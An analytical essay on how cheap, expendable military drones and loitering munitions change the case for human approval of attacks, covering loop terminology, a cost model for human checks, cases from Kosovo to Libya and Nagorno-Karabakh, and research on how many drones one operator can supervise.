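# How Cheap, Expendable Autonomous Machines Change the Reasons for Keeping Humans in the Loop

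## What the human does in the loop, and what makes a machine attritable

A human in the loop is a person who must approve what a machine does before the machine does it. Armed forces use the phrase mostly for weapons, and often for drones, which are aircraft with no pilot on board that someone on the ground flies, directs or at least watches. When armed drones first entered service, part of that person's job was to look after an aircraft that cost millions of dollars. Armies now also buy attack drones for a few hundred dollars each and expect to lose them in large numbers. It makes little sense to pay someone to protect a machine that cheap, but paying someone to supervise it may still make sense, depending on what else that person was doing.

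### Attritable and expendable machines

An attritable machine can be reused, but it is cheap enough that its owner can accept losing it in routine use. An expendable machine is meant to be used once.

Expendable aircraft came first. Hamilton's *Comparing the Cost-Effectiveness of Expendable Versus Reusable Small Air Vehicles* describes the decoys that US forces sent over Iraq on the opening night of the 1991 Gulf War to confuse the air defences. Small aircraft of this kind usually did not come back. A current example is LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that American engineers copied from the Iranian Shahed-136. In March, a senator told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) that US forces had just fired it in Iran, the first time the United States had used one-way attack drones in combat. James Giordano and John Bitterman's *Addressing and Amending “Attritability” of Unmanned Vehicular Systems*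 (2026), in Small Wars Journal, puts its price at $35,000.

"Attritable" is a procurement term whose meaning has changed with prices. Milonas, Knight and Hundman (2024), in *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, trace its first official use to a 1999 Pentagon test report on the Predator drone. The testers called it attritable because it cost less than $3.5 million and would reveal no sensitive technology if it came down over enemy territory. In 2020 the US Air Force suggested a range of $2 million to $20 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on categories of drones. The Army has applied the word to systems that cost about $500,000 each, and Milonas and colleagues apply it to a reconnaissance drone that starts at about $39,800. Congress has complained more than once that the term is ambiguous. Giordano and Bitterman found in July 2026 that no US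 statute, regulation or formal policy yet defined it.

They also object to defining "attritable" by price at all. A cheap drone that depends on scarce chips may be harder to replace than its price suggests, and a captured one can expose its sensors and software. The Royal Air Force's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* sorts uncrewed aircraft into disposable, attritable and survivable tiers. It also looks beyond price, counting both an aircraft's financial cost and its "exploitation cost", roughly what an enemy could gain from the wreck, as part of its value.

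The US military's accounting rules long discouraged treating small drones as expendable. In October 2024 the trade publication Breaking Defense reported that some soldiers hesitated to fly them because a dead battery or a gust of wind could bring an investigation into the loss of "non-expendable property". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended that practice in July 2025 with the Department of Defense memorandum *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025). He wrote that small drones "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes" and ordered the services to account for those under about 55 pounds as consumables. He was more cautious about autonomy, letting colonels and officers of equal rank test autonomous small drones only if the drones were non-lethal and the tests took place in controlled environments.

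### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a weapon waits until a person approves the attack. C-RAM, a gun system that protects US bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, works this way, although it could in theory operate without the person. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes the sequence. Radars detect and track the incoming round, and software marks off a no-fire sector around every friendly aircraft. An operator, who does not aim the gun, then confirms that the target is a rocket or a mortar round, checks that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button.

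With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The US Patriot air-defence system has an automatic mode of this kind. Scharre counts at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can switch to such a mode, because rockets and missiles may arrive faster than anyone can approve shots at them. Stopping the machine takes time and access. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing the pilots, but Defense One (2015) pointed out that the operators were beside the equipment and could disable it before it hit anyone else. A supervisor at the far end of a radio link can only send software commands, which work only while the link is up.

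A human is out of the loop when nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. The standard example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a weapon that flies over an area, waits or searches for a target, and destroys itself in the attack. Gregory Allen writes in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the Harpy, in its autonomous mode, circles for up to nine hours, compares the radar signals it picks up with an onboard library, and dives on the source of a match.

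Definitions of these terms vary. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons, following US Directive 3000.09, equates "in the loop" with weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. This includes "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody controls after launch, because a person has already chosen the target. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) counts a weapon with a human "on the loop" as fully autonomous if the oversight is too limited to matter. Everyday use is looser. DiNapoli (2026) notes in *The End of the Loop* that "in the loop" generally means only some degree of direct human involvement.

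### Four jobs

The loop terms describe where the person is but not what the person contributes. Scharre retells an episode from the air war over Kosovo that shows how much one person can be doing at once. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E jets went to attack a mobile radar in Serbia with a missile that an officer on board steered using a camera in the missile's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw the outline of a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the missile into an empty field.

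Scharre finds three roles in the story. The officer was an essential operator, because the missile could not hit anything accurately without him. He was a moral agent, because he judged that the target was not worth damaging a church. He was also a fail-safe, because he broke off the attack when the facts differed from the plan. These roles all concern the attack. A slightly different division that includes the machine helps show what a low price changes. A person in the loop can make the mission succeed, save the machine, prevent harm to people who should not be attacked, and answer for the result.

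In the last seconds of the Kosovo missile's flight, the officer could only prevent harm. The missile would be destroyed whatever he did, and the crew never found the radar, but his supervision was still worth having. People were supervising expendable machines well before drones became cheap, for reasons unrelated to the machine's price. The same is true of the Switchblade 600, a US loitering munition that costs about $100,000. Milonas and colleagues note that its operators can abandon an attack and commit to it again, which is useful even on a weapon that nobody plans to recover.

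Automation takes over the four jobs at different speeds. A satellite-guided bomb needs no one to steer it, but a crew that can watch the target and call the bomb off can still prevent harm. Scharre expects machines to replace the essential operator in many settings but doubts they will replace the moral agent or the fail-safe as easily. Answering for the result is different in kind, because a court cannot punish a machine, however good its software.

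### When a check pays for itself

The trade-off fits in one line. Let *v* be the value of the mission to whoever deploys the machine, *k* the price of the machine and *h* the harm of a wrong action, such as an attack on civilians or on friendly troops. A human check costs *s*, which covers the operator's time, the training and the radio link. The check may raise the chance of success by Δq, lower the chance of losing the machine by Δl and lower the chance of a wrong action by Δe. The deployer comes out ahead if the cost of the check is smaller than the sum of what it brings:

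s < v·Δq + k·Δl + h·Δe

This break-even condition for supervision follows the tradition of the Learned Hand rule in American negligence law. Judge Hand reasoned in 1947 that an owner is at fault for skipping a precaution if it would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. The skipped precaution in that case was keeping a human attendant aboard a barge.

It simplifies in three ways. It measures lives and money on the same scale, which the law of war does not allow a commander to do freely. It also treats each machine separately, whereas copies of one program can all fail in the same way at the same time. Scharre worries most about a failure of this kind, in which a fault or a hack turns large numbers of identical weapons on their own side. Finally, it assumes a fixed number of attacks, although Giordano and Bitterman argue that leaders will commit disposable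 machines more readily. Even so, it separates effects that arguments about cheap drones tend to treat as one.

Three reusable drones carry the same warhead and differ only in price. Suppose a human check lowers the chance of losing the drone by 2 percentage points and the chance of a wrong attack by 0.1 percentage points, and a wrong attack costs the deployer $5 million. The mission term is set to zero for now. Apart from the prices, the figures are invented.

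| Price of the drone (k) | Expected saving on the machine (k·Δl) | Expected saving on wrong attacks (h·Δe) |
|---|---|---|
| $3,500,000 | $70,000 | $5,000 |
| $35,000 | $700 | $5,000 |
| $500 | $10 | $5,000 |

If the check costs $200, the savings on machines cover it at the two higher prices, which justifies the operator's wages without counting harm to civilians. At $500, the savings no longer cover the check. The case for it then rests on the harm it prevents, which is the same in every row because the lower price reduces only *k*. With an expendable drone, the saving on the machine is about zero at any price, since the drone is lost even when everything goes well. Where capture would give an enemy something useful, *k* should include that loss too, so *k* falls more slowly than the price.

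The mission term can weigh against requiring human approval. Jamming, radio interference that cuts the link between a drone and its operator or blocks satellite navigation, can keep a drone from receiving the approval it must wait for, which makes Δq negative. If the target is worth $100,000 to the attacker and the need for approval lowers the chance of a hit by 30 percentage points, the check costs the attacker an average of $30,000 in lost success, six times what it saves on wrong attacks in the table. A fast salvo has the same effect without jamming, which is why the defensive systems that Scharre counts have modes that do not wait for approval.

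Designers therefore have to decide what a weapon does when its link goes dead. In the range of settings Scharre describes, a "fail-safe" weapon goes on to attack only targets that a person has already authorised, a "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one may pick new targets for itself. Fail-deadly is most tempting where the weapon is hardest to supervise. No one can catch a weapon's software errors while the link is cut, and *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a case for a legal minimum of human involvement by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that such errors are most dangerous in the conditions where autonomy is most needed.

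The table assumed the size of Δe, but a person who approves everything prevents nothing, and the deployer still bears *s* in full. In a statement quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020), the US delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons argued that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little judgment, if any. The US government had a stake in this argument, since it was resisting a rule that would require direct human control. But CNA (2018), a US research organisation that studies military operations, drew a compatible lesson from recent battlefields, that control over the trigger pull alone does not protect civilians adequately. Scharre, who favours keeping people in the loop, says their value depends on training and on a culture in which operators expect to overrule the machine.

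Another weakness of the harm term, *h*, is that the people hurt by a wrong attack usually aren't the ones deciding whether to pay for a check. The deployer therefore counts *h* only as far as law, command or politics holds them responsible for it. If a wrong attack does $5 million of damage and the deployer expects to answer for a hundredth of it, the $5,000 in the table falls to $50, and the $200 check costs the deployer more than it saves, though the harm to the victims is unchanged. Hand's rule deals with this by making careless owners liable for other people's losses, but that liability is much less certain in war. Human Rights Watch considered whether the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot itself could be held responsible when a fully autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, and found none of these options satisfactory.

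US policy partly addresses this by treating the decision to use such a weapon as a human one. A person must make it with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, so there is a commander to hold responsible. It is less clear how well this works when one commander is responsible for thousands of cheap weapons. Giordano and Bitterman warn that responsibility diffuses in large autonomous operations. This matters for the break-even condition because having a person who answers for the result is one of the ways harm reaches the deployer's accounts. A force that removes that person also lowers its own *h*, and with it the incentive to pay for any check on what its machines attack.

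## Loitering munitions before the war in Ukraine, 1980s to 2021

Some of the first expendable weapons that searched for their own targets had no human in the loop. They looked for a narrow type of target in places with few civilians. That explains the lack of an operator better than price does, because one of the weapons, a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile, was never cheap. When manufacturers began to build loitering munitions to attack vehicles and people, they brought the operator back, even though many of the new weapons cost far less.

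### Searching without an operator

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to attack air-defence radars. According to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), the operator chooses an area to search and the radar frequencies that count as a match, then launches. The Harpy needs no further approval to attack, and it carries no camera, so nobody can look at the target first. If the radar goes silent, the Harpy can break off the attack and return to circling, which is useful because crews often switch off their radars to hide them from such weapons.

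According to the missile history *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, crews fired the US Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile in the general direction of an enemy ship. Some distance from the ship's expected position, the missile began searching along a winding course, using a passive receiver to detect enemy radar emissions and its own radar to lock on to a target. The receiver could help identify a warship by the radars it was using, but an echo from the missile's own radar was weaker evidence because a tanker would also produce one.

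Both weapons were easier to accept because so few things could set them off. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, pointed out in a 2021 article, reprinted by Rešlová in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, that a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in a backpack. Bode and Watts add that some objects, such as armoured vehicles, are military by nature and very likely to stay that way, whereas a bridge is a lawful target only in some circumstances and a soldier may surrender. When a weapon attacks only a narrow type of target in an empty place, a wrong attack is already unlikely. A human check can then prevent few errors, so Δe in the break-even condition is small.

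The Harpy was still harder to control than the defensive guns and missiles that shoot down incoming munitions. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives three reasons why people can judge the effects of those defensive systems fairly well. The user knows roughly where the weapon will fire, is close enough to switch it off, and can understand what will trigger it. The Harpy fully meets only the last condition. It may strike anywhere in its search area, far from the person who launched it, and a matching radar frequency doesn't show whether people live next to the antenna. The commander's main chance to prevent harm is therefore in choosing the search area. The same was true of the Tomahawk, because a merchant ship might be passing through the area it searched.

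The Navy withdrew the anti-ship Tomahawk in 1994 and converted it for attacks on land, according to Seaforces Online's *rgm-109 tomahawk ugm tlam*. The most likely reason is that the missile was hard to use at long range. At roughly 480 knots, it took about half an hour to cover its maximum range of some 250 nautical miles. In that time a warship travelling at 30 knots could move 15 nautical miles, and the crew that launched the missile had no way to send it a new position. The Soviet navy, the missile's obvious target, had also ceased to exist.

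An operator with a video link might have found the ship, so the lack of one hurt the mission as well as endangering other shipping. A miss was also expensive, since land-attack Tomahawks bought in 2016 cost about $1.36 million each, based on figures from Seaforces Online.

The US Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) had a harder task because it had to pick out targets on land. According to a programme briefing published by the Federation of American Scientists, the Army and the Air Force began developing it jointly in 1990. The developers weighed laser radar against other kinds of seeker and changed the airframe from a glider to a powered aircraft.

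LOCAAS never entered service. Its lack of a human operator may have counted against it, but is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had tested a version with an operator in the loop, which flew more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes while searching for, identifying and reporting targets. LOCAAS was designed to attack by itself and had no obvious technical need for an operator, so Lockheed was probably responding to doubts about control. The company called the test a success, which suggests that it could have met those doubts without abandoning the weapon.

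### The operator returns with a camera

IAI began work on the Harpy's successor, the Harop, in the late 1990s and unveiled it in 2009. The Harop has a daylight and infrared camera and a two-way link to an operator on the ground. Bode and Watts identify four points of human control. The operator chooses the search area, can redirect the munition in flight, inspects the target on video before approving the attack, and can call the attack off if the situation changes, for example if a civilian comes into view. Manufacturers call this last option a "wave-off", after which the operator can use the same Harop for another attempt.

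The person who launches a Harpy is accountable for the result but has almost no way to prevent harm after launch. A Harop's operator can prevent harm until late in the attack. The operator can also help the mission succeed by using the camera to find a missile launcher whose radar is off. In a limited sense, the operator can save the machine too, since calling off an attack keeps the munition for a better target.

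The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan created demand for much smaller loitering munitions. The Switchblade 300, made by the US company AeroVironment, launches from a tube that a soldier can carry. US special forces reportedly used it in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. The operator points the camera at a target, and the onboard computer, rather than the operator, flies the munition there and follows the target if it moves. The operator still chooses the target and can still prevent harm.

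Bode and Watts estimate that a Switchblade 300 costs around $50,000, although one press estimate put it as low as $6,000. They compare this with about $140,000 for a Hellfire missile and $32 million for some versions of the Reaper, the reusable drone that carries it. The Switchblade was also far cheaper than the anti-ship Tomahawk, yet a person had much more control over each attack. The change of target explains this better than the change of price. A weapon can identify a radar by its signal, but a fighter in a village may look much like a farmer. An operator was needed to hit the right person and avoid hitting the wrong one, so Δq and Δe both rose, and the fall in *k* mattered little by comparison.

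The video link was also a weakness. AeroVironment's chief executive said in 2020 that more autonomy would make the company's munitions harder to stop with electronic countermeasures. Company officials later said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today".

### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2016 and 2020

Azerbaijan may have been the first country to use a loitering munition in combat, during fighting with Armenian forces over the Nagorno-Karabakh region in April 2016. A spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry said that a Harop had hit a bus carrying Armenian volunteers and killed seven of them. According to Bode and Watts, nobody has established how closely an operator controlled that attack. They could not establish the degree of operator control in the larger war of 2020 either.

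By 2020 Azerbaijan had an estimated 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers, all Israeli designs. It seems to have used loitering munitions mainly against radars and missile launchers at first, and later against artillery, armour, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas. It also reportedly converted old Antonov An-2 biplanes to fly by remote control and sent them towards Armenian air defences as decoys. When the radars began to track the biplanes, Harops homed in on the radar signals.

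The biplanes were sent to attract fire, so nobody needed to protect them. The role of the people supervising the Harops is less clear. IAI describes the Harop as a human-in-the-loop weapon, but some analysts say that it homes in on radars autonomously. In that mode, it would work much like the Harpy. Bode and Watts suggest that the Harop may be able to attack without human assessment, even if armies currently operate it with a person in the loop.

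The 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war made loitering munitions famous, but it offers little evidence about how people controlled them. About 4,000 Armenian soldiers died, and the share killed by these weapons is unknown. Video and photographs confirm heavy equipment losses but don't show which munition caused each one. Azerbaijan also flew the Bayraktar TB2, a reusable Turkish drone.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

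A better-known claim about autonomous attack comes from Libya. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo there, described an offensive a year earlier in which forces of the Government of National Accord, with Turkish support, drove back troops loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" then hunted down the retreating troops and their supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that weighs about 7 kilograms and carries an explosive charge into its target. According to the panel, these weapons were programmed to be able to attack without a data link to the operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

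The UN Panel of Experts on Libya did not state which mode the Kargu-2 was in during the attacks, and its use of the word "or" leaves open the possibility that remotely piloted drones carried them out. Some news outlets nevertheless reported this as the first time a robot had hunted people by itself. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis published at West Point, noted that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. The panel used the phrase "significant casualties" to describe losses among the Pantsir air-defence systems of Haftar's forces, but the article that Rešlová reprints took it to mean casualties among the forces themselves.

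Experts also disagreed about what the passage implied. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that machine learning had guided the attacks. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but doubted that anyone knew whether it had been. He added that the fighting had also involved rockets and howitzers, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon. According to Kallenborn, a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not it is operating autonomously, so an observer could not settle the question by watching.

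A munition that attacks without a data link does not necessarily choose its own target. In a 2018 promotional video, the manufacturer, STM, advertised that an operator could enter a target's coordinates and let the Kargu-2 fly there. But the panel's word "find" suggests a search, and the same video appeared to show the munition detecting a parked pick-up truck, which it then struck.

Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that STM denied the Kargu-2 could attack autonomously. STM's chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button, and that its autonomy was mostly for navigation and for telling people, animals and vehicles apart. Before the panel's findings appeared, however, STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". Afterwards it dropped the word "autonomous" from its description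 of the weapon and emphasised that an operator carried out the strike.

Bode and Watts think the wording probably changed while the technology stayed the same. That seems right, but it makes both STM's earlier claims and its denial less credible, because companies have reason to exaggerate autonomy when selling weapons and to play it down when accused of building killer robots.

### What operator approval amounted to

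Other manufacturers also promised that an operator would approve attacks. The Australian company DefendTex said its munitions would never attack without a person's authorisation. Poland's WB Group said the operator of its Warmate "has full control and bears full responsibility". It also advertised a "fully autonomous attack mode", but only against targets that someone had already selected. Elbit Systems called the SkyStriker "fully autonomous" and said it struck targets designated by an operator. In these cases "autonomous" seems to mean mainly terminal guidance, in which onboard software steers a weapon through the last part of its flight to a target that a person has chosen.

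Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, two academics who study war and international relations, catalogued 24 loitering munitions from 10 countries to find out how much human control remained. They collected information on each weapon's navigation, targeting and operator's role from brochures, defence ministries, news reports, social media and earlier catalogues. They then looked at how armies had used such weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. They produced the study with Article 36, a group that proposes limits on autonomous weapons, and both academics favour a binding treaty.

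| Feature | Munitions out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Some automated or autonomous navigation | 24 |
| Advertised for use in populated areas | 18 |
| Able to carry a warhead designed for use against people | 14 |
| Apparently fitted with target or object recognition software | at least 8 |
| Described in at least one source as using AI | 2 |

Most of the 24 munitions came with a promise that a person would approve the attack, and a majority had a wave-off option. Bode and Watts argue that such control can become "more nominal than meaningful". A soldier using a portable munition near the front is under stress and may accept whatever target the software suggests, a tendency known as automation bias. The soldier may also have very little time to decide. Elbit said that a SkyStriker operator could abort an attack up to two seconds before impact, about as late as the officer over Kosovo steered his missile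 away from the church. That officer had only one missile to watch, but WB Group claims that one person can control ten Warmates at once.

The catalogue clearly supports Bode and Watts's concern about the move from radar sites towards people and cities. It is weaker evidence that human control has already declined, because it records what companies advertised, and Bode and Watts say they cannot tell whether armies used the autonomous functions.

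The conclusion also depends on what loitering munitions are compared with. A Harop operator has more control over an attack than a Harpy operator, and a soldier can abort a Switchblade attack after launch but cannot recall a mortar round. Bode and Watts answer that a loitering munition may strike anywhere in a wide area, because its exact target is unknown at launch. This objection is serious for a munition that selects its own target, but much weaker for one that waits for an operator to inspect and approve the target, as long as the operator has enough time and information to do so properly.

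The detailed rules of engagement for these weapons are mostly secret, so it is harder to establish what armed forces required of their operators. In public, officials tended to praise the weapons' results. An adviser to Azerbaijan's president called the Harop very effective, and the head of the US Marine Corps valued loitering munitions for hitting targets beyond the range of his mortars and artillery.

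The published rules required the operator to use judgement about the attack. US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan generally had to be reasonably certain that a target was legitimate before firing, a standard known as positive identification. A 2012 US directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but did not require a person to approve every shot.

Militaries seem to have used autonomous weapons more cautiously than the directive's wording required. In a statement to UN talks in August 2021, reproduced by Rešlová, the International Committee of the Red Cross said that these weapons were mostly used against certain military objects, for limited periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. The Red Cross was arguing for new limits and had an interest in showing that they would fit existing practice.

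A wave-off can also be a legal duty. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the treaty, but many lawyers regard these duties as binding on all states. A Harop operator can act on new information for as long as the video link works, but whoever launches a Harpy in its autonomous mode has to do the checking beforehand.

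## Swarms and low-cost aircraft: how many machines one person can supervise, 2003 to 2022

An operator who is inspecting one Harop's target cannot inspect another's. This hardly matters to a force with a few dozen munitions, since it can train an operator for each. A force that buys aircraft by the hundred is likely to run out of trained operators before it runs out of aircraft. The cost of each check then includes more than the operator's wages, because the operator cannot supervise any other machine until the check is over. In the break-even condition for supervision, a lower price reduces *k* but can increase *s*, the cost of the check.

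### Aircraft to buy in bulk

Early military drones often needed several operators per aircraft, according to *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs*, and armed forces wanted one operator to control several aircraft.

They also wanted cheaper aircraft. The US Air Force's research on low-cost attritable aircraft dates to 2014, according to The War Zone's *XQ-58 Valkyrie Drone Family Has Grown To Five Variants*. Popular Science's *Air Force Wants Cheap Attack Drones It Can Lose In War* describes an early request to industry for strike drones cheap enough to bring "mass" to a battle. An enemy would have to spend heavily to shoot them all down. The Air Force would accept a shorter service life in return for a low price.

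In 2016 the American company Kratos won a $40.8 million contract to build a demonstrator, which became the XQ-58A Valkyrie. Defence Procurement International's *Breaking The Cost Barrier of Unmanned Systems* (2019) gives price targets of $3 million or less per aircraft for orders of up to 99 and $2 million or less for orders of 100 or more. The $2 million price excluded sensors and weapons. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the Valkyrie proved that a high-performance uncrewed aircraft could cost under $3 million. The War Zone reported that Kratos's chief executive later quoted about $6.5 million and attributed the figure to low production numbers.

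At these prices, a human check could still pay for itself by saving aircraft, but finding people to do the checking was harder. Dean's *Attritable Aircraft* describes the Air Force's Skyborg plan, in which a fighter's crew would give orders to uncrewed aircraft, including the order to release weapons, while software flew them. Planners considered pairing two uncrewed aircraft with each F-35. Dean also reports that, in Air Force experiments, one person could safely supervise up to seven aircraft, given good enough software.

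In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake in California. The Department of Defense said the drones made decisions collectively, flew in formation and adjusted when others joined or left the group, with no drone acting as leader. MIT engineering students designed the original Perdix, and later versions used only commercial components. The Pentagon hoped to build the drones in batches of up to 1,000, and its later Replicator programme had a similar aim.

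One person could not have piloted all 103 drones individually. They could fly for a little over 20 minutes, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon’s new drone swarm heralds a future of autonomous war machines*, and 20 minutes divided equally among them is less than 12 seconds each. Instead, a person gave the swarm objectives. In an interview with Smithsonian Magazine, Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people control drones, compared this to choosing "plays" from a playbook.

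William Roper, who ran the office behind Perdix, nevertheless stressed that humans would always be in the loop. That was true only in a loose sense, because a person chose what the group should do and the drones worked out how to do it. The test involved no attacks, so it did not show whether anyone could approve strikes by 103 drones.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Robotics researchers had already developed a way to estimate how many machines one person can handle. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, a 2003 paper by Olsen and Goodrich, two computer scientists at Brigham Young University, starts with neglect time (NT), which is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to get the robot working properly again.

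A robot therefore takes up a fraction IT / (IT + NT) of the person's time. If every robot takes the same fraction, the number that one person can handle is the inverse of that fraction. Researchers call this number fan-out:

fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

The "+ 1" is the robot the person is attending to, and NT / IT is the number of others the person can serve before the first needs help again. If each drone needs 30 seconds of attention and can then fly unattended for 270 seconds, fan-out is 270 / 30 + 1, so one person can handle ten drones.

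Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, point out that nobody can drive two cars at once, because a driver can hardly neglect a car at all, whereas a factory robot may run for months after a day of setup. A weapon can move between these extremes in a single flight. Its operator can leave it alone for a long time while it crosses open water. In the last seconds of an attack, an operator who wants to be able to call it off has to watch it constantly, which reduces neglect time to zero and fan-out to one.

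Neglect time is also shorter when the supervisor requires a higher standard of performance, as Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) note in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. A force could thus raise its fan-out on paper by tolerating more mistakes, without improving its drones.

People also tend to step in before they have to. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress by itself. The times were much too long, because people supervising the robots steered them away from dead ends early and gave them short, easy goals, not trusting them with harder ones. A cautious supervisor therefore handles fewer machines than the formula predicts. When the machines carry weapons, that caution is part of the supervisor's job.

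### When ten drones arrive together

The formula works with averages, so it assumes that the drones need help at different times. If all ten reach their targets in the same half-minute, they need 300 seconds of attention, and the operator has only 30. The operator can check one target properly while nine drones wait, or give each target three seconds. The total work over the five minutes is the same as before, but the operator can't do most of it in time.

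A commander could avoid the queue by spacing out the arrivals, but the defenders could then deal with the drones one at a time. Much of the advantage of attacking in large numbers comes from arriving together. If each target is worth $100,000 to the attacker and nine drones miss their chance to strike while they wait, the delay costs $900,000. A commander facing that loss will think even a quick and accurate check is not worth making.

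Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula by adding waiting time, WT:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. If ten drones arrive together, the first waits zero seconds and the last waits 270, for an average of 135. The corrected fan-out is 270 / (30 + 135) + 1, or about 2.6. That is slightly too low, because a smaller group forms a shorter queue. Four drones would wait 45 seconds on average, for a fan-out of 4.6, and five would wait 60 seconds, for a fan-out of 4, so one person can manage four drones but not five. Even this limit assumes that a drone can circle safely while it waits.

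To measure such delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, mostly military officers or cadets, supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each used one of four versions of the control software. The simplest showed the schedule as a table of text. The most automated armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. In the busier sessions, accounting for the measured delays reduced the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the software.

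Most of the delay came from operators failing to notice a problem, which caused 72% of the waiting time in the busier sessions. Some left a drone circling because they had forgotten to fire. One version of the software warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule, but its users focused so much on perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people tried each version, so the experiment is weak evidence about which software is best, though it is better evidence that software meant to help operators can also take up their attention.

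### One commander and about 100 robots

The largest practical test was OFFSET, a programme run by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). It considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations. Teams of engineers tested their swarms in mock towns on US Army bases. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and answered "Yes!" to the question in the title.

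The robots were small quadcopters and wheeled vehicles that cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. Their commander worked in a room with no view of them and wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town. The mission was to gather intelligence, find an important target and secure it. The commander could order a "tactic", such as surveying a building, and let software choose which robots to send. The robots then planned their own routes. For larger movements, the team had written a mission plan in advance, and the commander could start a whole group of robots with a single signal.

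Adams and colleagues recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined these into a workload score, and counted 60 or more as overload. They collected data on 12 shifts, four of which used only simulated robots.

| Period | Estimates showing overload | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 shifts | 377 of 12,181 | 3.1% |
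| 16 November, 35 minutes with visitors watching | 70 of 432 | 16.2% |
| 16 November, after the visitors left | 57 of 1,216 | 4.7% |
| 17 November, shift with radio failures | 76 of 1,250 | 6.1% |

The 3.1% average has the same weakness as the basic fan-out formula: it mixes busy minutes with quiet ones, when the commander was waiting for robots to return or for the network to restart. The 16.2% figure is a better guide to a large attack, because during those 35 minutes the commander was trying to keep as many robots moving as possible for the visitors.

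The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds on 17 November, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was struggling to give orders to about 30 simulated robots. It had little to do with the size of the swarm. On another occasion the robots' reported positions were half a minute or more out of date, and a commander described the team as "flying blind". Such failures would be more common under enemy jamming.

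The workload scores are uncertain. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues took the visual workload from a model of one person supervising one drone. The task was mostly visual, so the scores could miss a good deal of strain. However, stress seems to have raised some of the physical scores, making the commanders look busier than they were. There were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system.

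"100 robots" is also a generous description. On the day of the visit the team had 91 real robots available, and 74 set out while the visitors watched. The commander reached a total of 103 after the team added 30 simulated robots. The commander also had help from people who changed batteries, watched for safety problems and managed the communications. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account by another OFFSET team, lists five human roles, including a "swarm health engineer" who monitored the network and the individual robots.

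The exercise showed that one trained person can direct many cheap robots if most orders go to groups. The commanders found it much harder to choose robots individually. One said that whenever they could not rely on automatic allocation, they were "stuck in the mud" and had no attention left for anything else. A rule requiring a person to approve every attack would put an operator in much the same position.

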